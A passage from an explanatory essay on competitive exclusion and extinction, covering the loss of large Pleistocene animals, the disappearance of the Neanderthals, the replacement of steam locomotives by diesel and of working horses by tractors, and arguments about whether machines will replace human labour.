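This explanation predicts lighter losses where human species had lived longest. The pattern broadly fits, since southern Asia also kept many large animals, while Australia and the Americas lost most of theirs. Nobody has established what the defences were, though animals might have become warier or evolved to breed faster. Bergman and colleagues found declines on every landmass, including Africa, so any such defences gave only partial protection.

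Alternatively, early humans may have eliminated Africa's most vulnerable species, leaving only the tougher ones. Giant tortoises fit this idea well. They disappeared from Africa first, then from mainland Eurasia, and much later from Australia, the Americas and many islands.

Large plant-eating mammals fit it less well. *Lower speciation, not higher extinction, drove African megaherbivore diversity collapse* (Cantalapiedra, Lazagabaster and colleagues, 2026) analysed 396 African species of hoofed mammals and elephant relatives over 23 million years. The largest species were already dwindling before any human ancestor could hunt them. They went extinct no faster than smaller species, but produced new species more slowly. Extinction rates for animals of all sizes roughly tripled as the continent dried out.

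Cantalapiedra and colleagues also found no sign that large animals in Africa were more likely than small ones to go extinct in the last 130,000 years, whereas Svenning and colleagues think they were. They may disagree partly because they counted different animals. Svenning and colleagues included all land mammals, among them many small species that suffered few extinctions, while Cantalapiedra and colleagues included only plant-eaters, most of them fairly large.

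In southern Africa, hunters may have gradually depleted large prey without eliminating most species. *Prey size and putatively fat-rich prey decline* (Barkai, 2026) covers 71 collections of bones that people left there over 250,000 years. Animals weighing over a tonne supplied about half the meat in the oldest collections and 8 per cent in the most recent. However, the older sites are mostly on the coast and the later ones mostly inland, so part of the change may reflect where people lived.

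Africa's diseases may also have kept human numbers down, because parasites there had evolved alongside people. We can't use southern Asia to tell which explanation is right, because people there had also lived for a long time with both the animals and the parasites. Long exposure to people is a good predictor of whether large animals survived, but we don't know how much of its effect comes from defences the animals evolved.

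### Hunting, habitat change and competition

Researchers can't reliably say what share of the loss hunting, fire and disease each caused, but the kinds of animals that died out give some indication. Hunting explains why large, slow-breeding animals suffered most on every continent. Fires that people lit, or diseases they brought, should have harmed many small species too.

Habitat change is hard to separate from hunting, because large plant-eaters keep vegetation open. *On the ecological impact of prehistoric hunter-gatherers in Europe* (2025) simulated how people could have produced the vegetation of the early Holocene. Without lighting fires, they would have had to reduce the amount that large animals ate by 80 to 90 per cent. With fires, almost any reduction up to 82 per cent was possible. Habitat change probably mattered most after the spread of farming and on islands, where people also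 brought rats, dogs and other animals that preyed on native species.

Competition for food explains little of the loss of giant plant-eaters, because people didn't eat the grass and leaves these animals needed. It could explain more of the loss of large predators, such as *Smilodon* and the dire wolf, since people hunted the same prey. But starving carnivores usually chew more bone, and Svenning and colleagues report that the teeth of the last large carnivores show no sign of food shortage.

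Hunting therefore probably caused most of the losses among large plant-eaters, and some predators and scavengers died out because they lost that source of food. Competition may have contributed to the loss of large predators. Little of this resembles the competition in Moravec's market.

### Which large animals survived

All 11 surviving plant-eaters that weigh a tonne or more live in Africa or southern Asia. They are three species of elephant, four of rhinoceros, the hippopotamus, the giraffe and two kinds of wild cattle. Elsewhere, the survivors were mostly smaller and bred faster, and some may have lived in places that were hard for people to reach. Some species also shrank. American bison were on average 37 per cent larger in the late Pleistocene than they are now.

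Migrating did not protect hoofed animals from extinction. *Phylogenetic evidence that migratory behavior increases ungulate extinction rates* (2026) estimates that 24 of the 29 hoofed species that died out between about 14,000 and 10,000 years ago could migrate.

A few species survived because people found them useful alive. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, is extinct, but there are more than a billion cattle, making them among the most numerous large mammals on Earth. At least one of the two domestic camels has also outlived its wild form. But people decide where cattle graze, which of them breed and when they die.

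Horses died out in the Americas but survived in Eurasia, where people domesticated them. Europeans later brought them back to North America, and many now live wild there, so the continent can still support them. Some wild animals have also recovered where people chose to tolerate them. Europe's bison have increased more than 160-fold since the early 1960s, and its wolves about 19-fold.

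## The disappearance of the Neanderthals

Neanderthals were among the large mammals that disappeared after *Homo sapiens* arrived. They had lived in Europe and western Asia since at least 430,000 years ago. Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* were closely related enough to have children together. They hunted many of the same animals, and both made tools, used fire and lived in small groups, so their niches probably overlapped more than those of most animals in the other fossil cases. Neanderthals were also a single species, so their case doesn't require drawing conclusions about one species from the fate of a clade.

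### Arrivals, overlap and the last reliable dates

*Homo sapiens* reached Neanderthal territory several times before settling there permanently. *Mapping Interactions of Homo neanderthalensis and Homo sapiens* reviews the oldest possible case, a skull fragment from Greece, though some researchers dispute which species it belongs to. These are the main arrivals, with rounded dates:

| Years ago | Place | What happened afterward |
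|---|---|---|
| More than 200,000 | Apidima Cave, Greece | Neanderthals lived there later |
| 120,000–90,000 | Skhul and Qafzeh caves, Israel | Neanderthals lived in the area later |
| 54,000 | Mandrin Cave, France | Neanderthals returned |
| 47,000 | Ranis, Germany | The newcomers left few or no living descendants |
| 45,000 | Bacho Kiro Cave, Bulgaria | Other groups largely replaced the newcomers in Europe |
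| 41,000 or somewhat earlier | Much of Europe, with tools called Aurignacian | *Homo sapiens* stayed |

The latest Neanderthals are reliably dated to about 41,000 to 39,000 years ago. Younger dates exist, but bones of this age contain so little of their original carbon-14 that slight contamination with modern carbon can make them appear much too young. A 45,000-year-old bone retains about 0.4 per cent of its original carbon-14. If modern carbon makes up 1 per cent of the sample, the bone will appear to be about 35,000 years old.

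Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, describe a likely example from Goyet in Belgium. One Neanderthal bone was dated to 37,000 to 36,000 years ago, but varnish had probably contaminated it. Its mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child, is identical to that of another Goyet bone dated to 43,000 to 42,000 years ago.

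In 2014 Tom Higham and colleagues estimated that Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped in Europe for 2,600 to 5,400 years. The finds from Ranis, announced in 2024, suggest a longer overlap across the continent, but the overlap within a single region was often shorter. Igor Djakovic and colleagues estimated 1,400 to 2,900 years for France and northern Spain. In Belgium, radiocarbon dates for bone tools suggest that the two species may never have met. Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues (2023) found that they coexisted longest where plant growth was high and stable, as we would expect if food limited one or both of them.

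### How few Neanderthals were there?

*Pathways at the Iberian crossroads*, a 2025 simulation study, cites estimates of the total Neanderthal population ranging from 5,000 to 150,000. If 5 per cent of them lived in Iberia, the population there was between 250 and 7,500.

Mitochondrial DNA suggests Neanderthals had already been through one crisis. Fotiadou and colleagues compared 59 Neanderthal sequences and found that nearly all late Neanderthals, from Spain to the Caucasus, belonged to one maternal lineage. It began to diversify about 65,000 years ago, probably in south-western France. The team thinks cold had earlier confined Neanderthals to a smaller area, from which they spread again as the climate improved.

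Small populations often become inbred. A child of related parents inherits some identical stretches of DNA from both, and long stretches indicate that the parents were close relatives. Neanderthals from the Altai Mountains in Siberia had many long ones. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* (2019) reports bone defects that inbreeding could explain. For years, such evidence made genetic decline a popular explanation for the extinction.

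*Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test so far of whether Neanderthals were in genetic decline before they disappeared. The team recovered DNA from 27 Neanderthals at ten sites in Belgium and France, all from the last 13,000 years or so of the species' existence. The best-preserved genome, from a woman at Goyet, had no excess of long stretches in which both copies of the DNA were identical, a sign of inbreeding. Harmful mutations were no more common in late Neanderthals than in early ones, and genetic diversity had not fallen. Benjamin Peter, a co-author of the study, says in *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* (Day, 2026) that this population "does not seem to be dying out".

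This makes slow genetic deterioration an unlikely main cause, at least in north-western Europe. But it doesn't rule out a rapid collapse, because a population can vanish within a few generations before its DNA shows any sign of decline, as the thylacines did. The result also doesn't show how inbred the last Neanderthals were in southern Spain or the Caucasus.

### How a slight difference ends a small population

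Suppose that 5,000 Neanderthals live in a region and that births and deaths are equal, at 40 per 1,000 people a year. Then deaths rise to 45 per 1,000, or births fall to 35. The population now shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year. After t years, its size is:

N = 5,000 × (1 − d)^t

Here d is the yearly rate of decline, in this case 0.005. The table gives the result after 1,000 years for several values of d. The middle column is the average number of each woman's children who survive to adulthood, if a generation lasts 25 years.

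| Yearly decline | Surviving children per woman | People left after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 5,000 |
| 0.1 per cent | 1.95 | 1,840 |
| 0.3 per cent | 1.86 | 250 |
| 0.5 per cent | 1.76 | 33 |
| 1 per cent | 1.56 | None |

In the fourth row, every four women together raise about one child too few to keep the population stable. A poorer diet, a new disease or more hunting accidents could cause this shortfall, and the effect on the population would be the same.

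The example leaves out how a shrinking population affects the food supply. As with the large animals that people hunted, a loss smaller than the maximum growth rate would normally only reduce the population to a lower level, because each survivor would have more food. But if newcomers eat the food that the missing Neanderthals would have eaten, the decline continues, so competition can turn a small disadvantage into extinction.

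*Living on the edge* (2019), by Anna Degioanni and colleagues, made this calculation more realistic by using separate rates for different ages. In its model, the Neanderthals died out in less than 2,000 years if the survival of the youngest children fell by a little under 1.5 per cent, and in 10,000 years if it fell by 0.4 per cent.

Degioanni and colleagues also tested disease and violence. An infection from *Homo sapiens* that cut infant survival by 10 per cent would have eliminated Neanderthals much faster than the archaeological record suggests. They also doubt that an epidemic could have spread through such a sparse population, and they think violence could have destroyed only local groups. But newcomers spreading across Europe could have brought disease or conflict to one region after another.

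There is some direct evidence of violence. At Goyet, people butchered and apparently ate several Neanderthals, and chemical traces suggest that the victims came from elsewhere. Nobody has established whether the people who butchered them were other Neanderthals or *Homo sapiens*.

### Could bad luck have been enough?

Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, asked whether Neanderthals could have died out even if they had been identical to modern humans and had never competed with them. They simulated populations of 50 to 5,000 people over 10,000 years, subject to three dangers that conservation biologists associate with small populations.

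The first was inbreeding. The second was the Allee effect, in which a population grows more slowly as it becomes sparser, for example because people struggle to find mates or hunting partners. Gause's growth equation assumes the reverse. The third was chance. If a small band has four children, the chance that all are the same sex is one in eight, while in a population of thousands such imbalances average out.

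Inbreeding alone eliminated only the smallest population. Allee effects could eliminate populations of up to 1,000 if no more than a quarter of the women gave birth each year. With all three dangers combined, even the largest population could die out within 10,000 years.

The main difficulty is that Neanderthals survived for hundreds of thousands of years and then died out just as *Homo sapiens* settled in Europe, which is odd if their numbers were always this precarious. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that the newcomers may have broken up the Neanderthal population by settling between its groups, which would have strengthened all three effects without any competition for food. That would still be active displacement. The suggestion fits poorly with the well-connected groups that Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found in Belgium, unless those groups became isolated very late.

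### Simulations of climate and competition

The climate scientist Axel Timmermann reached a very different conclusion from Vaesen's team in *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020). He simulated both species moving across a map of changing temperature, rainfall and vegetation. According to Popular Archaeology's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction*, the central assumptions were that the two species ate the same food and that a small fraction interbred. Timmermann could switch each process on or off.

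Abrupt climate swings mattered in some regions, particularly northern Europe, but did not eliminate the Neanderthals. The simulation produced a realistic extinction only when *Homo sapiens* was much better at exploiting scarce food.

This is what the competition equations predict when two species need exactly the same food. But Timmermann assumed that complete overlap, and he adjusted the size of the advantage until the simulated extinction looked like the real one. The simulation therefore shows that competition could have caused the extinction, but it isn't independent evidence that *Homo sapiens* had the advantage. Clive Finlayson, who has long studied the Neanderthals of Gibraltar, made a similar complaint about an earlier study of volcanic ash. He objects in Scientific American's *Did Modern Humans Not Environmental Catastrophe Extinguish the Neandertals?* that researchers blame modern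 humans by default when they fail to find an effect of climate.

A newer simulation gives *Homo sapiens* a decisive role without requiring any superiority. In *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens' dispersal* (2026), Marco Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues estimated how much plant growth and prey each part of Europe could provide, and how much of the prey other predators would have taken. They then simulated bands of both species under many different assumptions. Rueda (2026), in *Por qué desaparecieron los neandertales*, reports these results:

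- Plant growth fell sharply between 45,000 and 40,000 years ago. This eliminated Neanderthals in some regions but rarely everywhere.
- When the population of *Homo sapiens* stayed small, Neanderthals died out in only 2 per cent of runs.
- When Neanderthals were highly mobile, they died out in 16 per cent of runs. When they moved less, they died out far more often, because isolated bands could not exchange members or resettle places where others had died.

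A species can be driven extinct by a competitor of equal ability because both draw on the same limited supply of food. If newcomers take half the places where bands can live, the Neanderthals become fewer, more scattered and more vulnerable to bad luck. In 2017 Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman showed that migration favors *Homo sapiens* in such a contest. If *Homo sapiens* dies out in Europe, more can come from Africa or the Near East, but no one can replace the last Neanderthals. Given enough time, the species with reserves will win even if both have equal odds in every encounter.

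However, *Homo sapiens* reached densities up to 25 per cent higher than Neanderthals did in some of Vidal-Cordasco's simulations. A species that can sustain more people on the same land has an advantage in the competition equations, even if no individual is better at anything. So the real newcomers may still have had an advantage, despite the result that extinction doesn't require one.

Other recent work questions whether the two species met often enough to compete. *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3* (Burke, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2026) models where each could have lived. According to Ancient Origins' *Study Rules Out Climate and Competition as Sole Causes of Neanderthal Extinction*, their suitable habitats never overlapped by more than 5 per cent. But such models infer what a species needs from where archaeologists have found it. If *Homo sapiens* kept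 Neanderthals out of good land, their sites would overlap little even though both species wanted the same places.

The Iberian simulation provides the clearest case for passive replacement. Ancient Origins' *Model Reveals Extreme Rarity of Encounters Between Neanderthals and Modern Humans* reports that Neanderthals there were already few and mostly confined to the coasts when *Homo sapiens* reached the north about 42,000 years ago. The team also considered larger Neanderthal populations but judged them inconsistent with the archaeology, partly because populations that large should have survived.

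The earlier crisis that Fotiadou and colleagues found is some evidence that climate alone did not cause the Neanderthals' extinction. Neanderthals retreated during a cold period before 65,000 years ago and later spread across Europe again. After 45,000 years ago they retreated once more, but this time *Homo sapiens* was moving into the empty land, and the Neanderthals never recovered. This is only one comparison, and the two cold periods differed. Still, it suggests that climate reduced the Neanderthals and the newcomers made the loss permanent.

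### Exclusion or absorption?

The Neanderthals did not vanish completely, since people whose ancestors lived outside Africa typically get 1 to 2 per cent of their DNA from them. Two studies in 2024 estimated when Neanderthals and modern humans interbred. Leonardo Iasi and colleagues compared 59 ancient genomes with those of living people and concluded that most of the interbreeding took place between about 50,500 and 43,500 years ago. Arev Sümer and colleagues analysed ancient genomes from Ranis in Germany and Zlatý kůň in the Czech Republic, and estimated that it took place 49,000 to 45,000 years ago.

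A third 2024 study, by Liming Li and colleagues, found that Neanderthals carried DNA from much earlier contacts with *Homo sapiens*. This DNA made up 2.5 to 3.7 per cent of their genomes, and most of it entered more than 100,000 years ago. Some early migrants therefore left descendants among the Neanderthals even though their own populations disappeared.

Such mixing could in principle have ended the Neanderthals as a distinct population without anyone dying early. Andrea Amadei, Giulia Lin and Simone Fattorini make this case in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (2025). They assume that small groups of *Homo sapiens* repeatedly joined Neanderthal populations and that neither had a genetic advantage. The Debrief quotes their estimate that such mixing could replace almost all Neanderthal DNA in 10,000 to 30,000 years.

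If modern human immigrants make up a fraction m of the parents in each generation, the Neanderthal share of the DNA after g generations is (1 − m)^g. When m is 1 per cent, only ten of every 1,000 parents are immigrants. After 400 generations, or 10,000 years, the Neanderthal share falls to 1.8 per cent, close to the figure in living people.

Absorption and competitive exclusion should leave different evidence:

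| Evidence | Expected if excluded | Expected if absorbed | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA of the last Neanderthals | Little or no recent *Homo sapiens* ancestry | More and more *Homo sapiens* ancestry | No recent *Homo sapiens* ancestry in 16 Neanderthals from the last 50,000 years |
| DNA of later people | Little from Neanderthals | A share that reflects how many Neanderthals there were | About 1 to 2 per cent |
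| Length of contact | Can be short | Long, unless many newcomers joined at once | Often 3,000 years or less in one region |

The DNA of the last Neanderthals is the strongest evidence against absorption. At the rate in the example, Neanderthals would have had about 33 per cent *Homo sapiens* DNA after 1,000 years of contact. Recent mixing would have left long stretches of *Homo sapiens* DNA in their genomes, but Bossoms Mesa and colleagues looked for such stretches and found none. By contrast, all 13 *Homo sapiens* genomes from Eurasia older than 40,000 years contain Neanderthal DNA, and four of those people had a Neanderthal ancestor four to ten generations back.

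The share of Neanderthal DNA in later people also seems too small for absorption to explain the disappearance. If 20,000 Neanderthals had merged completely with 100,000 newcomers, their descendants would have averaged about 17 per cent Neanderthal DNA. Natural selection has since removed some of that DNA, and later migrants diluted what was left, which is why *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe* simulates the spread of farmers from Anatolia as well as the first arrival of *Homo sapiens*. The modern percentage therefore understates how much mixing there was, but probably not by enough for most Neanderthals to have been absorbed.

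The Neanderthal DNA in living people also resembles that of a Neanderthal from Croatia slightly more than that of the woman from Goyet, though the difference is statistically clear only when Bossoms Mesa and colleagues pool everyone's DNA. They conclude that most of the mixing took place outside north-western Europe. The difference suggests that the Neanderthals of Belgium and France contributed little to later people.

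Some absorption may still have hastened the Neanderthals' disappearance. One explanation for the one-sided pattern is that children of mixed couples usually grew up among *Homo sapiens*. If so, each of them was a child lost to a Neanderthal group that, as in the earlier example, may have been raising only slightly too few children to maintain its numbers.

None of this evidence shows whether Neanderthals were outcompeted by *Homo sapiens* or died out through bad luck or cold, because late Neanderthals would lack *Homo sapiens* ancestry in either case. Comparing equally cold places with and without *Homo sapiens* could help, but current dates are seldom precise enough.

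### Were modern humans more intelligent?

None of the simulations tests whether *Homo sapiens* won by being cleverer, as many accounts assume. Timmermann's simulation requires *Homo sapiens* to have had an advantage in getting food, but he thinks it could have come from better hunting techniques, stronger immune systems or higher birth rates, according to Archaeology Magazine's *Computer Model Simulates Neanderthal Extinction Scenarios* (2020). Only the first has much to do with intelligence, and people can learn a hunting technique from others without being clever enough to invent it.

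Neanderthal brains were about as large as ours, but some biological evidence suggests they differed in other ways. In 2022 Anneline Pinson and colleagues found that the modern human version of a gene called *TKTL1* produced more neurons in developing brain tissue than the version Neanderthals had. Nobody knows how much difference this made to a whole brain, let alone to hunting or raising children.

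Archaeologists have also found more ornaments, more art and signs of wider exchange networks at *Homo sapiens* sites than at Neanderthal sites, which may reflect the number of people in contact with one another. *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* (2026) builds on the theory that large populations preserve more inventions, which in turn support larger populations. Of two species with the same innate abilities, one could then end up with few people and simple tools, and the other with many people and better tools. The second would be the superior competitor because of its population size and tools, even though its members were no more able individually.

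The known differences in behaviour between Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* have narrowed. Johnson (2026), in *¿Qué les pasó a los neandertales?*, reports that scientists now credit Neanderthals with many of the sophisticated abilities once thought unique to *Homo sapiens*. The historian Sahlins (2026), in *'News reports tweaked the science to speak to contemporary anxieties'*, argues that theories of their extinction often reflect the fears of the time. There is reason to examine such theories carefully, though a theory that reflects those fears may still be true.

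The failure of the early arrivals is hard to explain if innate intelligence decided the outcome. *Homo sapiens* reached Mandrin Cave about 54,000 years ago, and Neanderthals later reoccupied it. The people of Ranis lived among the last Neanderthals and also left few or no descendants. The groups that finally stayed may have had better tools, more people or better luck, but there is no evidence that they were born more intelligent than the groups that failed.

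## Steam locomotives and working horses

Railway companies' records show that they gave up steam locomotives because other engines could move the same traffic more cheaply. Nobody recorded why the Neanderthals or South America's native predators died out, so Strotz and Lieberman used locomotives to find out what competitive exclusion looks like when the cause is known. Palaeontologists can then look for the same pattern in fossils. They argue that locomotives meet all four of their criteria for identifying competition as the cause.

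### How steam locomotives changed as rivals appeared

The data come from Locobase, which lists almost every steam locomotive design ever built, about 16,000 in all. The series runs from 1829, starting with Stephenson's *Rocket*, to 1964, the last year in which builders produced several new designs. For each year, Strotz and Lieberman calculated the average, highest, lowest and most common tractive effort, the force a locomotive can pull with. That force limits how heavy a train a locomotive can move and how fast, so it describes nearly everything a locomotive does, and few animals, if any, have a trait that informative.

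Three kinds of rival appeared during that time. An electric tramway opened in Berlin in 1881, the first mass-produced car went on sale in 1901, and a railway took delivery of the first commercial diesel locomotive in 1925. Other causes of the decline are fairly easy to rule out, because engineers still know how to build steam locomotives, rail freight grew over the period, and the real price of coal stayed level while the rivals were competing.

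Until 1881, the average pull followed what statisticians call an unbiased random walk. Each year's figure was the previous year's plus a step up or down, and the steps had no preferred direction. From 1882 to 1945 the steps tended to go upward, and after 1945 the average fell. Strotz and Lieberman compared four models of the first two phases, and almost all the statistical support went to the walk without a direction before 1881 and to the walk with one afterward. The highest and lowest values changed at other times:

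| Date | Change in steam locomotives | Likely reason, according to Strotz and Lieberman |
|---|---|---|
| From 1881 | Average pull rises steadily, and the highest rises faster | Electric trains take over suburban services that need little pull, while demand grows for fast intercity trains and freight |
| From 1901 | Highest pull rises faster still | Cars appear |
| First World War | Highest pull peaks | The US government takes over the railways, and the largest engines strain couplers and barely fit through tunnels |
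| From 1921 | Lowest pull starts to rise | Cars take passengers as highways spread |
| From 1945 | Average and most common pull fall | Diesel spreads once wartime restrictions end |

Strotz and Lieberman turned this history into a general model with three stages. An incumbent without direct rivals is in a "safe zone". When a rival appears, the incumbent enters a "danger zone" and shifts towards work that the rival does badly. It can still survive there if competition stays limited or if it finds a new role. But physical limits eventually stop this shift, as couplers and tunnels did for steam. The "extinction zone" begins when rivals also enter the part of the market that had been safe, which for steam was the light work done by the least powerful engines. Extinction is then inevitable in this model, though a crisis can delay it. During the Second World War, for example, heavy traffic and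 oil shortages briefly revived steam production.

This account is weakest on the change in 1881. One tramway in Berlin cannot have altered locomotive design across Europe and North America in the same year. Demand for fast intercity trains and heavy freight was also growing, so railways would have needed stronger engines even if nobody had invented electric ones. Competition certainly ended steam, but it may not have caused the first change in the curve.

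Diesel also shows how long a rival can exist before it has much effect. According to American Heritage, diesels did 12 per cent of the switching (moving wagons around yards) on American railways in 1941, 7.7 per cent of the passenger work and 0.2 per cent of the freight haulage. That was 16 years after the first commercial diesel. Yet by 1960 builders in Europe and North America had completed their last mainline steam locomotive. Most fossils would not reveal delays of this length, so they matter more to people forecasting a replacement than to palaeontologists.

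### The same pattern in extinct dogs

Strotz and Lieberman looked for a similar pattern in the borophagines, extinct North American dogs that cats and other carnivores may have outcompeted. They used body size in place of pulling force and calculated the subfamily's largest, average and smallest sizes over time. Body size began to shift when the first direct competitor appeared, and it shifted further as more competitors arrived and their niches overlapped more with the borophagines' own.

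This is suggestive, but large size has advantages of its own, such as the ability to kill bigger prey. The hesperocyonines, the other extinct dog subfamily, also evolved large meat-eaters. A better test would check whether the pattern appears only in clades that met new rivals. Strotz and Lieberman acknowledge that nobody has yet compiled the data to find out how common the pattern is. In the University of Kansas' *Extinction of steam locomotives derails assumptions about biological evolution* (2023), Lieberman says it is very hard to find evidence that competition plays a big role in evolution.

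### Selection by buyers

Strotz and Lieberman suggest two conditions for replacement: the niches overlap almost completely, and the incumbent cannot take up a new role. Steam locomotives met both, so we cannot tell from their case whether either condition is necessary.

Locomotives also differ from animals in that they don't breed. Builders made them because railways ordered them, and steam died out because the orders stopped. Existing engines often kept working for years, and China ended its last mainline steam services only recently. In a birth–death model, origination fell to zero while many existing engines stayed in service for their normal working lives.

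Buyers select differently from nature. A railway manager can reject steam because of a forecast, whereas natural selection can act only on animals that have already lived. Buyers can also keep an inferior machine for reasons unrelated to its performance. Britain's railways were short of capital between the wars, which delayed electrification, and they went on using steam into the 1960s. Most importantly, the buyers were not among the competitors, and the railways that chose to replace steam with diesel benefited from the change.

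### Horses before and after the tractor

Working horses are a useful intermediate case, because they are animals but their owners decided how many there would be. Few horses could breed without an owner's consent. In 1920 the United States had more than 8 million geldings (castrated males) and only 129,000 stallions (Olmstead and Rhode 2001, *Reshaping the Landscape*).

The steam locomotive did not reduce the demand for horses overall. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 29 coaches ran daily between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and only one by 1833. But railways brought so many goods and passengers to their stations that the need for short local journeys grew, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. An observer in 1900 could reasonably have concluded that machines created more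 work for horses than they destroyed.

The internal combustion engine changed that. Olmstead and Rhode report that the number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. *Less Horses*, a wartime newspaper item, dates the peak for farm horses to 1915 and for mules to 1925. Mules worked mainly in the South, where farmers adopted tractors later. The animal numbers below come from Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959), and the tractors' share of farm pulling power comes from Olmstead and Rhode.

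| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Tractors' share of pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | almost 26 million | 11 per cent |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 40 per cent |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 65 per cent |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 88 per cent |
| 1958 (animals), 1960 (tractors) | 3.3 million | 97 per cent |

Horses disappeared from cities even faster. About 3.45 million lived off farms in 1910, and only 380,000 in 1925.

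Horses and tractors worked together on farms for decades because their niches at first overlapped only partly. Early tractors could plough but could not weed between rows of growing crops. Tractors took over the horse's remaining tasks one at a time. The Farmall tractor of 1924 could cultivate row crops, and rubber tyres, introduced in 1932, made tractors good at hauling. In 1940, 53 per cent of farms had horses or mules but no tractor, 19 per cent had both, and fewer than 5 per cent had only a tractor. By the early 1940s, most farms no longer needed a horse for anything.

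Competing animals may evolve to overlap less, but tractor makers had an incentive to increase their machines' overlap with horses, because each task that still required a horse was a reason not to buy a tractor. Partial overlap therefore protected horses only until engineers built tractors that could do the remaining tasks.

### When a horse costs more than it earns

A farmer who keeps a horse only for its work will want it as long as

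v > f + c

Here v is the value that the horse's work adds in a year, f is the cost of its feed, and c is the cost of everything else, such as shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time. A better tractor lowers v even if the horse is as strong as ever, because the tractor can do most of the same work.

Feed became cheaper as the number of horses fell. A farm horse needed the crops from about three acres a year, and in 1915 the country used 93 million acres of cropland to feed its horses and mules. Tractors replaced the animals and freed that land for other uses, and the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. This is the reverse of Moravec's price argument, in which necessities become too expensive for the losers. Horses declined anyway because demand for their work fell faster than the price of their feed.

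Cheap feed slowed the decline of working horses, much as a shrinking animal population declines more slowly when the survivors have more to eat. The real price of horses also more than halved between 1915 and 1925, which helped them compete, especially in the South, where few tractors suited cotton. But cheaper hay did not reduce the other costs, c. In the comments on the LessWrong post, its author suggests that these costs explain why cheap feed was not enough. Olmstead and Rhode's figures support this. By 1944, tractors were saving American farmers about 760 million hours a year in looking after animals, compared with 940 million hours in the fields.

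Most of the decline came from reduced breeding. Breeders compared the price of a grown horse with the cost of raising a colt to that age. Olmstead and Rhode call the ratio of the two "Dobbin's q". When it is below 1, raising a colt loses money. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that a lasting 10 per cent fall in the ratio reduced the number of colts per horse by about 7 to 9 per cent. Around 1930, breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million colts needed each year to maintain the population. The average age of working animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935.

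Farmers rarely killed the horses they no longer needed, at least at first. In 1940, federally inspected slaughterhouses took only 6 per cent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms. Csorba reports that the share had risen to 49 per cent by 1956, and that most of the meat was fed to dogs and cats. Olmstead and Rhode think many farmers kept their old horses because they were attached to them.

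The number of horses and mules lagged behind their replacement by machines, so it understated how far that replacement had gone. By the mid-1920s, farms still had more than 20 million of these animals, but horses usually accounted for only 15 to 30 per cent of the new pulling power that farmers were adding.

### The return of the horse for leisure

Horse numbers later recovered because people wanted horses for riding, shows and racing. Olmstead and Rhode cite an official count of 5.3 million horses and related animals in 1999, almost all of them for recreation. In 2005, US Equestrian publicized an estimate of 9.2 million horses, including 3.9 million for recreation, 2.7 million for showing and 0.8 million for racing. These surveys used different methods, and the figures for 1960 and earlier cover only farms, so the recovery was probably smaller than it appears.

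Part of the earlier increase in horse numbers has since reversed. American Horse Publications' *Results from the 2023 National Equine Economic Impact Study Released* puts the number of horses at 7.2 million in 2017 and 6.6 million in 2023. The American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024) reports that yearly registrations in 11 major breed categories fell by 55 per cent between 2001 and 2022.

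Horses therefore fit Strotz and Lieberman's suggestion that an incumbent can survive if it has another role. (Steam locomotives have one too, as tourist attractions and museum pieces, but it supports very few of them.) However, most of the horses that benefited were not the ones that had lost their work. Thoroughbred breeders registered about 2,000 foals a year in the 1920s and more than 50,000 by the late 1980s, while the number of mules collapsed. The new role also depended on people having money for an expensive hobby, and horses could not have brought that about.

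### Are workers like horses?

The economist Wassily Leontief made horses a standard example in arguments about whether machines will replace human labour. *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979) uses them to explain why productivity statistics can mislead. If a region harvests 1,000 tonnes of grain every year while tractors replace half of its 100 horses, output per horse rises from 10 tonnes to 20, so horses seem to have become twice as productive just as they are becoming obsolete. For the same reason, rising output per worker is poor evidence that workers are safe from replacement.

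In the early 1980s he went further, arguing that a machine could in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions, and that human labour would then become less important, as horses had when tractors arrived (reprinted on the blog Fabius Maximus, 2015). He thought computers were different from earlier machines, which had mostly replaced muscle, because they were taking over mental work (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2016). Unemployment in the United States was above 10 per cent in 1982 but has generally stayed well below that since. Many economists therefore came to regard his warning as a failed prediction, although the record for horses also looked reassuring in 1900.

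One common reply relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two producers can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?* (Hendrickson, 2026) gives an example in which Betty can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas, and Adam can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas. Betty is better at both, but she gives up half a banana for each carrot she grows, while Adam gives up only a quarter, so it makes sense for Adam to grow carrots and trade with her.

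Horses also had a comparative advantage, but machines still replaced them. In an example from the LessWrong post, a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). A tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The farmer has 3 acres to plough and can sell any hauling. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor needs two-fifths of the day for the other two and can haul 30 ton-miles in the time left. Without the horse, the tractor can haul only 20, so the horse is worth 10 ton-miles a day. If hauling pays 10 cents per ton-mile and the horse costs $1.20 a day to keep, the farmer loses 20 cents a day on it. Comparative advantage guarantees that the horse has some useful task, but it doesn't guarantee that the task pays for the horse's upkeep or that people's work pays a living wage.

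In the comments, the post's author sketches a model of when wages would fall. Capital can go either into equipment that people use or into machines that work without people:

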